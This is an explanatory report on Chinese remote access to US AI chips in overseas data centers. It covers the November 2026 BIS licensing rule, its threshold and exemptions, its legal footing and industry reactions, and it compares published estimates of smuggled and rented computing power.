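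### Data centers in the United States

A Chinese company can also rent chips in the United States. Selling chips to a company in California for use there is not an export, and under the BIS opinions, renting them to a Chinese company was not an export either. Tan says this left BIS with few ways to restrict access to American data centers, although it could set conditions on chips going abroad. The November 2026 rule does not cover data centers in the United States.

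The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from these data centers (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). The center attributes most of that to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. The center's range is 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so its estimate gives little more than an order of magnitude. ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's US business, and some of the chips may serve TikTok rather than train Chinese models.

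Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. The low American share is consistent with this, but Southeast Asian data centers are also closer to China and to many of ByteDance's users.

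### Does it matter that the chips stay outside China?

Jensen Huang told the Senate on December 3, 2026, that remote access to chips was "a feature of the last policy" rather than a loophole. But he also said that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, Rogelberg reports. Critics of rental make the same comparison to argue that the United States should restrict both.

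They are right about training. The weights the engineers brought back from Malaysia were as useful in China as weights trained in a Shanghai data center would have been. BIS cites this kind of training in its November 2026 rule as a reason to restrict rental.

The difference is greater once the model is finished. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips keeps the model but needs other chips to run it, and serving millions of users takes many. The company also cannot take the rented machines apart to study them, resell them, or keep them if relations with the United States break down. Tan adds that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, require physical chips, though intelligence analysis does not.

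A few thousand chips can train a capable model, though the largest American training runs use far more. DeepSeek reported training V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. INF Tech rented 2,300 chips, each more than twice as fast. Tan also presents the argument that individual rentals may be too small to matter, because INF Tech's chips could adjust a leading model but were "orders of magnitude fewer" than the company would need to train a new one. That argument was too optimistic even when the rental became public.

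### Watching tenants and cutting them off

A data center operator can measure how many chips a tenant uses, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them without reading the tenant's files. These measurements can help distinguish training from running a chatbot, because training usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. They do not show what a model is for.

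Cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they could. In the Malaysian case, the data center did not report its customer and asked it to use a local company, which both expected to attract less scrutiny. A data center whose income depends on Chinese customers cannot be relied on to police them. The US government also has less power to demand records from a Malaysian cloud company than from an American one. According to the Federal Register, BIS requires Chinese H200 buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users, but this screening would also be hard to verify.

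Cutting off a tenant is easier than recovering a smuggled chip, because the data center only has to disable an account. But it has to do so before the tenant downloads the model weights, and the download could take only minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The American government would also need the data center's cooperation, or some way to punish it for refusing.

Tan describes the ability to cut off rental as leverage the United States can use only once, so it may be better to save it for a more threatening moment. But the threat loses value as Chinese chips improve, and a cutoff would not affect models that tenants have already trained. Supporters of restrictions argue that closing the cloud route would give the United States more leverage when it decides whether to license physical chips.

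### Who earns the money

Nvidia earns money from rented chips whether the user is American or Chinese. Its representative told Huang and Lin that running the world's cloud services on American infrastructure also helped national and economic security. The idea is that Chinese developers will keep writing software for Nvidia's chips and customers elsewhere will keep buying them.

How much of the income reaches American companies depends on who owns the data center. When ByteDance rents from an American cloud company, the rent also goes to an American company. In the planned Malaysian cluster, Nvidia would have earned money from its chips, but Aolani would have collected the rent. Aivres, which has links to Inspur, would have supplied the servers.

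Chinese tenants may also displace American ones when chips are scarce. Huang and Lin describe a case from early 2025 in which an American cloud company was going to lease 200 AI servers in Malaysia, but a company from Beijing got them instead. Nvidia would probably have sold those servers anyway. The revenue argument is stronger when there are more chips than other customers want.

Access to Nvidia chips has not persuaded Beijing to give up on Chinese ones. Tan notes that the Chinese government increasingly requires technology companies to use domestic chips. Restrictions could push data centers in third countries toward Chinese suppliers, but those suppliers currently have very few chips to export.

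In 2025 China retaliated against the 50 percent rule by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many weapons and electronic products need, though American tariffs also contributed to that decision. Limits on rental could provoke the same response regardless of their effect on sales. Countries that host data centers could also resent the loss of business.

### Can a tenant hide who it is?

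Small rentals are fairly easy to hide. The Chinese universities in the tender records bought AWS access from intermediaries, so AWS may not have known who the final user was. A tenant can also set up a shell company, disguise its location with a virtual private network, or divide a job among several data centers so that its full size isn't visible at any one of them. Splitting a training run slows it down because the chips must exchange data over longer distances, but separate experiments are easy to divide.

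In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report some large training runs. It had not finalized the rule when Reuters examined the tender records that August. The checks would have made it harder to rent computing power from an American company under a false name, but they would not have applied to an independent data center in Malaysia.

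A $2.5 billion cluster is much harder to hide than a small rental, because the data center's owner and lenders will want to know that the main customer can pay for years. Press reports identified ByteDance, Tencent and INF Tech by name. A license requirement for large rentals can therefore work even if many small tenants escape notice, provided that the data center's owner would lose more by lying than by giving up the customer.

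## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring a license for large rentals of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies to all data centers outside the United States and covers chips they already own as well as new ones. BIS also began requiring a license for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them.

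BIS regulates how companies supply and use the chips but did not ban remote access itself, so the rule can cover a data center in Kuala Lumpur while it does not cover one in California.

### How the rule came about

BIS asked the public about this kind of rental in October 2023. By November 2026, Congress was pressing the Commerce Department over smuggled chips. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported on November 12 that officials were finishing a rule to stop such rentals. BIS released the text four days later.

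The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The press release gives no reason for the arrangement, which leaves BIS to handle licensing and enforcement under a rule that other parts of the government wrote.

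The 132-page text is an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment on it. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue it without prior notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

Because of an executive order, BIS uses the term "super intelligence" where its earlier rules referred to artificial intelligence. The chips are the same ones BIS already controlled.

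### When a large rental needs a license

Under the main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who exports or re-exports advanced AI chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese companies. "Chinese" here is shorthand for any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. Morrison Foerster notes that the provision also covers servers and related software and technology, but not HBM sold on its own.

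A data center with one large Chinese tenant may therefore need a license for all its future chips. Suppose a company in Osaka rents 1,000 H100s to a firm in Beijing and orders 16 more for a local hospital. As Morrison Foerster describes the provision, the hospital's chips need a license too, because their data center is over the threshold. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

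The access can be direct or indirect, and the data center can provide it "to or for" the Chinese company. A rental through a broker in Singapore and a job that the data center's own engineers run for a Chinese customer should therefore both count.

"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in the EAR, which includes awareness of a high probability. A server maker that has read a loan document naming ByteDance as the main tenant clearly has knowledge. One that sells to a new cloud company with no announced customers may not, but BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly. The test is what the seller knew at the time of the sale, so a server maker does not break the rule if an honest buyer takes on a Chinese tenant a year later.

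The de minimis rule, which normally exempts foreign-made products with little American content, does not exempt covered US-origin chips. Under section 744.24, such a chip remains controlled even after a foreign company has built it into a larger machine, and Morrison Foerster says the control applies at every point in the supply chain.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary buys the chips itself. In principle, ByteDance therefore has a better chance of using a cluster in Malaysia if a Malaysian company owns it than if its own subsidiary does.

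### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia rates each chip in its GB200 systems, part of the Blackwell generation, at about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

2,500 × 16 = 40,000 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips.

A GB200 rack holds 72 chips, so 300 chips would fill a little over four racks. They would cost about $13 million at the $43,000 per chip implied by the Indonesian purchase. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import more than twice that much computing power each year without a license.

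INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia contain 2,304 chips:

2,304 × 40,000 ≈ 92 million TPP,

which is nearly eight times the threshold. The other large rentals that journalists have reported are also well above it:

| Customer and location | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed AI developer, Malaysia | 2,400, if they were H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell | 92 million | 8 |
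| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 Blackwell | 1.4 billion | 120 |

The B200 figure assumes 36,000 TPP per chip, because Nvidia rates these chips slightly lower in ordinary eight-chip servers.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the threshold by putting 500 H100s in each of two linked buildings. Many cloud companies run their data centers this way for reasons such as keeping a service running when one site loses power, and they may now have to work out which of their sites count as one.

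The rule is less clear about whether to add together the computing power that different customers rent. If ten Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s in the same data center, together they use about 15.8 million TPP, but none of them comes close to the threshold alone. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster uses the plural, while Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up computing power.

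The threshold also measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how much it uses over time. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, in about two months. On 760 chips the same training would take

2,048 × 2 ÷ 760 ≈ 5.4 months.

That is slow for a company racing its competitors, but not impossible. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will allow better models each year.

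### Chips that are already abroad

Data centers outside the United States hold many advanced chips that they bought lawfully. BIS covers these chips when their use changes. If a data center in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for Thai banks and later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai, the owner or operator needs a license before the rental begins. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale, so it also covers a business that bought them secondhand.

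BIS set a 90-day deadline for data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold. If they want to continue, they must get a license by February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions". This means they may have trouble getting more chips, but BIS does not state outright that an unlicensed rental becomes illegal on February 18. Losing access to new chips could put a cloud company out of business if it needs them every year or two, but would matter less to a company that plans to run its existing cluster until it wears out.

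BIS was more lenient with chips in transit, generally giving suppliers 30 days to complete shipments already on their way when the rule took effect. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of research by SemiAnalysis, gives the deadline as December 21, the first Monday after the 30 days run out.

### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which video comes next. It argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as training advanced AI models. The exemption matters most to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose apps need a lot of computing power to serve hundreds of millions of people outside China.

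A recommender can run on the same chips as a language model, and training the two can look similar from outside because many recent recommenders use the same kind of neural network as a chatbot. A provider that relies on the exception will therefore need some way to tell what its tenant is running, which cloud companies usually prefer not to know. ByteDance could also rent 5,000 chips for TikTok in good faith, then find that it needs only 3,000 at night, leaving 2,000 that could train a language model.

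A provider could reduce this risk by reserving machines for the recommender and loading the software itself, but it would then no longer be selling the flexible service that makes cloud computing attractive.

### Five countries where most buyers need a license

Under the second part of the rule, BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The 12 million TPP threshold does not apply to this requirement, so a university in Bangkok that wants one server with eight H100s may need a license even if no Chinese company will use it.

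The requirement does not apply if the recipient is an American company or has an American ultimate parent, as long as the supplier reports the transaction. Stan says these reports are due monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without waiting for BIS approval, while a Malaysian, Japanese or French company there has to apply. This gives American cloud companies an advantage in some of the world's fastest-growing data center markets.

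The exclusion waives only the destination requirement. If an American cloud company rents Tencent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, section 744.24 still applies. The older headquarters test also remains in force, so a company headquartered in San Jose with a parent in Shenzhen would still need a license to receive the chips in Malaysia.

The commerce secretary may add a country to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, make it harder for those countries to get chips, or put the companies involved on the Entity List. The threat to restrict imports is unusual in an export control rule. It probably matters more to Malaysia's government than another licensing requirement would, because Malaysia sells the United States far more than it buys.

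The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, which BIS never enforced. In addition, it tightens the Foundry Due Diligence Rule for companies that manufacture or package advanced chips. If a processor's designer is based in a country where restricted data-center chips need a license, these companies now have fewer ways to show that the processor is not such a chip. A design company in Singapore, for example, will find it harder to get an ordinary processor made unless BIS has approved or authorized the company.

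### May BIS regulate a service?

BIS decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and it has not formally reversed that position. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the exemption without entirely overturning it.

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology, as well as certain activities by Americans. Renting out a server is not among these, so BIS attaches the license requirement to the server.

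The rule has a strong legal basis for new chips. BIS has long required licenses for goods based on how the buyer will use them, and prohibiting their use to rent computing power to ByteDance differs little in law from prohibiting their use to design missiles.

The argument is harder to make for chips already abroad. BIS can argue that a data center makes an in-country transfer when it stops working for Thai banks and starts training models for a Chinese company, because the end use changes. The data center can answer that it has always used the chips to rent out computing power and has only found a new customer. It can add that, under the 2009 opinion, this customer receives no item. The answer is weaker if the new customer uses the whole cluster for five years.

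BIS has the weakest case against a rental that began before November 19 and continues unchanged, because nobody ships anything and neither the use nor the user changes. This may be why BIS threatens these data centers with restrictions on future exports, which it clearly has the power to impose, rather than fines.

Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about the legal status of past rentals contestable. BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls", which it describes as requiring a license to export chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If "for" includes chips that a Malaysian company bought to rent to ByteDance, some earlier deals may have been illegal.

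The history makes it hard to accept that these rentals were already violations. Providers could rely on BIS's own opinions, BIS asked in 2023 how it might deal with such rentals, and members of Congress introduced a bill because they thought BIS lacked the power to do so. The 90-day period would also make little sense if the rentals were already illegal. A court would probably ask whether the companies had fair warning, and they had very little for ordinary rentals through an independent data center. A provider that hid its customer from the chip seller is in a worse position, because false statements to an exporter can be illegal even if the rental was legal.

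A court may not settle any of this soon. The 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, but its best opportunity would come after BIS had tried to punish it, and few companies that depend on Nvidia chips will want to take that risk.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could end much of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend the 2018 act so that BIS could control foreigners' remote access to restricted items, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The bill would not itself require anyone to get a license; BIS would still have to write the rules.

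With this power, BIS could regulate access itself and would no longer need to show that a new tenant changed the use of a chip. It could require a license for a rental that began years ago. It could also regulate access to chips in Virginia or California that never leave the country, which it cannot do under section 744.24.

The breadth of this power is also a reason for caution. A foreign bank that keeps its records with an American cloud company might worry that a later administration could use the power against ordinary services, and competing European or Gulf cloud companies would gladly encourage that worry. Much would depend on how narrowly BIS used the power.

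The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when the rule took effect. On December 4, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it, along with the MATCH Act, among legislation "on the way". The rule may have made the bill less urgent, since BIS has done much of what the bill's supporters wanted. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But supporters still have good reasons to want a statute, because the next administration could repeal a BIS rule without Congress, and providers may challenge this one.

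### Nvidia and its partners

Before the government set a limit, Nvidia required its cloud partners to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, which left up to 49 percent for Chinese customers. If revenue is proportional to computing power, a partner with 10,000 H100s could have rented up to 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. Section 744.24 bases its threshold on TPP instead of revenue, and now requires a license above 760 H100s, or less than 8 percent of the same data center.

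A limit on the share of revenue a partner can earn from Chinese customers keeps it from depending entirely on them, but still lets Chinese use grow as the partner grows. Aolani, the cloud company whose main business was probably serving ByteDance, would have had trouble meeting the limit unless Nvidia counted ByteDance's business outside China as non-Chinese revenue.

After the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly went further than BIS required by halting shipments of its advanced AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, but not to Brazil, the fifth country in the rule. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, which will determine how long the halt lasts.

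Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in the region, though how much is unclear. TechSpot reports that the company's Singapore subsidiary had $104 billion of revenue in 2025, up 72 percent from the year before, but this includes some sales to Taiwan and China.

Cloud companies complain most about the deadline. An executive at one told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that "no one knows how to apply for this license". BIS has an online system for license applications, so the executive probably meant that nobody knew what an application for an existing rental should contain. An ordinary application lists a shipment's sender, recipient and goods, but a data center that has been renting the same servers to the same tenant since 2025 has no shipment to describe.

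Nanos and colleagues write that data centers with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. But in the five named countries, they now need a license to sell unless the buyer is American, so American cloud companies may be able to buy the chips cheaply.

### Lenders

Lenders to Malaysian data centers were already holding back before BIS published the rule, and its text did not reassure them. TechSpot reports that some bankers who had agreed to finance Aolani's project for ByteDance stopped issuing about $500 million of credit.

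Lenders worry that if BIS refuses a license, the tenant whose rent was going to repay the loan may leave, and the owner will have to find another one quickly while the chips lose value every month. Being unable to estimate the chance of refusal is enough to stop a bank from lending, even if the bank does not think refusal is likely.

SemiAnalysis valued the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure combines delays and cancellations, although their consequences are very different. Much of this business could resume if BIS approves many licenses in early 2027, but the total will probably grow if BIS refuses them, since it reflects only about two weeks of decisions.

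### Malaysia's missing records

On November 18, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country was seeking clarification of the rule from the United States and would notify 117 approved data center projects once Washington had officially explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

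Two weeks later, Johari asked the United States to name the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he told parliament the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules without proper records of chip customers. He wants the list so Malaysia can keep its own records and check whether the chips later go elsewhere, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026).

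This complaint is partly fair. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion, but Nvidia, the server makers and BIS itself hold much of the information needed to detect it. The new licenses and monthly reports will give BIS more information, but American law generally keeps license information confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

Malaysia could also collect the information itself, for example by requiring companies to get authorization to import servers, as India does. The government would then know who had the chips, but the requirement might worry some of the investors Malaysia has worked hard to attract.

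A list of importers would help more against smuggling than against unlicensed rental. If a company imported 200 servers, an inspector can count them to see whether any are missing, but would still have to find out who is logged in to them.

### What the rule leaves open

Chinese companies can still rent up to 12 million TPP in a data center without a license under section 744.24. This is enough to adjust an existing model, run experiments or serve a modest number of users. A company could also rent from several providers whose data centers are not linked. Training one model across them would be slow and difficult, but running a finished model across them would be much easier, since each user's question can go to a different site. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them overseas, and small rentals would suit the overseas work.

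BIS will also know little about remote access below the threshold, because a provider that needs no license files no application. The only record of the customer may be the provider's own.

The rule's largest gap is that it does not cover data centers in the United States. Section 744.24 would not apply if a Chinese company rented 50,000 chips in Texas. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may also build their own data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The rule could therefore move some Chinese demand from Malaysia to the United States, where cloud companies would earn the rent and the government could more easily identify the tenants. Some officials may regard that as an improvement, but it will not satisfy those who object to Chinese companies training advanced models on American chips anywhere.

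Countries outside the five are a smaller gap than they may seem, because section 744.24 applies to rentals almost everywhere. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan are well above the threshold, and the data center there has the same February deadline as one in Malaysia. But BIS learns about Chinese tenants differently in the two countries. In Malaysia, a locally owned data center must apply before it receives any advanced chips, which gives BIS a chance to ask about its customers. In Japan, South Korea or India, a locally owned data center can usually buy the chips without applying, so BIS depends on the seller to notice a Chinese tenant and on the data center to report one that arrives later.

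A provider that wants Chinese customers therefore has a reason to build its next data center in one of these countries. BIS can add the country to the list, but only after noticing the change, and adding Japan would be harder than adding Thailand.

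## How much computing power reached Chinese users and what it changed

The effect of BIS's November 2026 rule depends on how much computing power Chinese companies were getting through third countries. Nobody has a precise figure, because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies keep their customer lists private. Published estimates run to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, and probably at least as much computing power used remotely.

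### Counting in H100s

Most researchers convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's top speed on 8-bit calculations by that of an H100. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for China, counts as about 0.15. The unit suits training better than running finished models. An H20 reads its memory slightly faster than an H100, so its H100e figure greatly understates its usefulness for running a chatbot.

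### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) made the first public estimates. CNAS (2023) judged that smugglers could get thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China per year if they tried. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in during 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

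CNAS ran a simulation with many combinations of plausible values for the facts it did not know. It modeled shell companies that bought small batches from resellers, and cloud companies that acted as fronts, placing large orders and passing on some of the chips. As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. But it called these data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers can advertise the same server.

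In April 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, published a larger estimate in *Diversion and resale*. The median is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade.

At the export end, Epoch AI listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025. They range from a college student with six A100s to the Super Micro case, and add up to about 282,000 H100e. Some of these chips may never have reached China, and many other cases have probably escaped notice. Epoch AI's middle guess is that the public has learned of about a quarter of the trade. If half the alleged chips arrived, for example, the total would be

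282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 560,000 H100e.

The same calculation would give 1.4 million if only 10 percent of the trade had come to light, and about 180,000 if 80 percent had. Epoch AI based its guess at this percentage partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

The list also depends heavily on two cases. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90 percent of the total. The Megaspeed figure comes from about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them at other warehouses, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

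At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 sellers with anywhere from 204 to 12,000 chips each. Taking the geometric middle of each range gives

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips.

Epoch AI then added chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, so there is some evidence for their number, but how much they sold is much less certain.

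ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. After the Super Micro charges became public, that one case raised the median estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000.

The three estimates are similar, but they share some assumptions. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number and size of sellers. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, the later estimates probably did too.

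### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 12 that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of electric power had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed to stay within US limits. Nanos and colleagues repeated the figure on December 4 and explained that SemiAnalysis had for years counted more chips leaving factories than it could find in data centers outside China.

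Nvidia rates its own server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s at about 14.3 kilowatts. If 1.5 gigawatts is the power of the servers, it would run either

1,500,000 kW ÷ 10.2 kW × 8 ≈ 1.2 million H100s

or

1,500,000 kW ÷ 14.3 kW × 8 ≈ 840,000 B200s, equal to about 2.1 million H100e.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a higher chip count, which would mean one kilowatt per chip, with little or nothing left to power the rest of the server.

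Even 1.2 million H100e is almost twice Epoch AI's median, though Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025 and SemiAnalysis wrote almost a year later. The main weakness of the SemiAnalysis figure is that it relies on private sources and a database for paying subscribers. A chip missing from known data centers could also be in a warehouse or an unreported data center.

### Estimates of chips used from abroad

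ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could remotely use about 1,026,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known and suspected clusters in Southeast Asia, the United States, Europe and elsewhere, then allowed for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty was a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set upper and lower limits instead. Companies bought about 20 million H100e worldwide from 2022 through 2025. King subtracted chips sold to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which left 16 million, then subtracted those that American AI developers use and some other chips that are not for rent, which gave an upper limit of 9 million. The lower limit, based on reported deals, was 670,000, and King thought the true number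 was probably close to it.

ChinaTalk's total for remote computing power includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad for themselves, so it already counts some of the chips their subsidiaries bought. Adding the "hundreds of thousands" of chips that one unnamed source attributed to subsidiaries to that total would count some twice.

| Estimate | What it covers | Middle estimate, H100e | Range | Main weakness |
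|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | Smuggled in 2024 | About 103,000, as Epoch AI converts it | 13,000–599,000 | Few known cases |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Builds on CNAS |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Share of smuggling detected is a guess |
| Nanos and colleagues, December 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | 1.2–2.1 million, converted from 1.5 gigawatts | None given | Private data |
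| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Secret contracts |
| King, May 2026 | Used remotely | Near the lower limit | 670,000–9 million | Upper limit includes nearly every chip for rent |

### China's other sources of chips

Only ChinaTalk estimated every source in the same unit:

| Source | H100e | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
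| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 100% |

The legal imports include about 1.5 million H20s, which have the computing power of only 224,000 H100s. Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-designed computing power, but ChinaTalk doubts that Huawei's chips always reach their advertised speed.

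Two checks weakly support the total. A separate ChinaTalk analysis estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, though its author admitted to more guessing. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If this counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million without remote access.

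Legal imports added little in 2026. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November.

### What trade data can show

Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on court cases or dealers' claims. Suppose a Taiwanese factory ships a server to Malaysia, and a trader there sends it on to Shenzhen. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia because it classifies exports by destination, while China records an import from Taiwan because it classifies imports by where the goods were made. This creates a gap between China's recorded imports from Taiwan and Taiwan's recorded exports to China.

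Nanos and colleagues found that the server imports China reports from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as the server exports Taiwan reports to China. Import values often include freight and insurance, and a shipment can leave in December and arrive in January, but such ordinary causes of mismatched trade data don't explain a difference this large.

The gap shows that the goods took an indirect route, but it doesn't show what they were. The customs category that Nanos and colleagues used also covers ordinary servers, which companies can generally send to China without a US license. The broader heading for computers includes laptops. The same ambiguity applies to the widely reported 366 percent increase in "chip" shipments to Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, it was an increase in Taiwan's exports of computer systems, from $402 million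 in March 2024 to $1.87 billion a year later.

Dividing the value of the trade by the number of units helps to separate AI servers from cheaper machines. Nanos and colleagues calculated an average of $350,000 to $450,000 for the Indonesian and Malaysian trade. If an AI server costs $400,000 and an ordinary one $10,000, an average of $350,000 means that AI servers make up

(350,000 − 10,000) ÷ (400,000 − 10,000) ≈ 87 percent of the units.

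This assumes that one unit is one server, and the answer is very different if customs officers count a whole rack as one unit. At the price in the Indonesian purchase, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips would cost about $3.1 million. One such rack and eight ordinary servers would also average about $350,000, but only one of the nine units would be an AI machine. AI machines account for at least 97 percent of the spending in both cases, so the average price is good evidence of AI spending but poor evidence of how many AI machines buyers got.

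Some expensive servers were also legal. The 40,000 H200s that Grunewald counts would fill 5,000 servers, worth about $1.5 billion at $300,000 each. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, so if the servers were assembled in Taiwan, they would also appear in the gap.

Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, this would be

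$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips,

or 550,000 H100e if they were all B200s. The true amount could be higher, since customs data miss servers that smugglers declare as something else.

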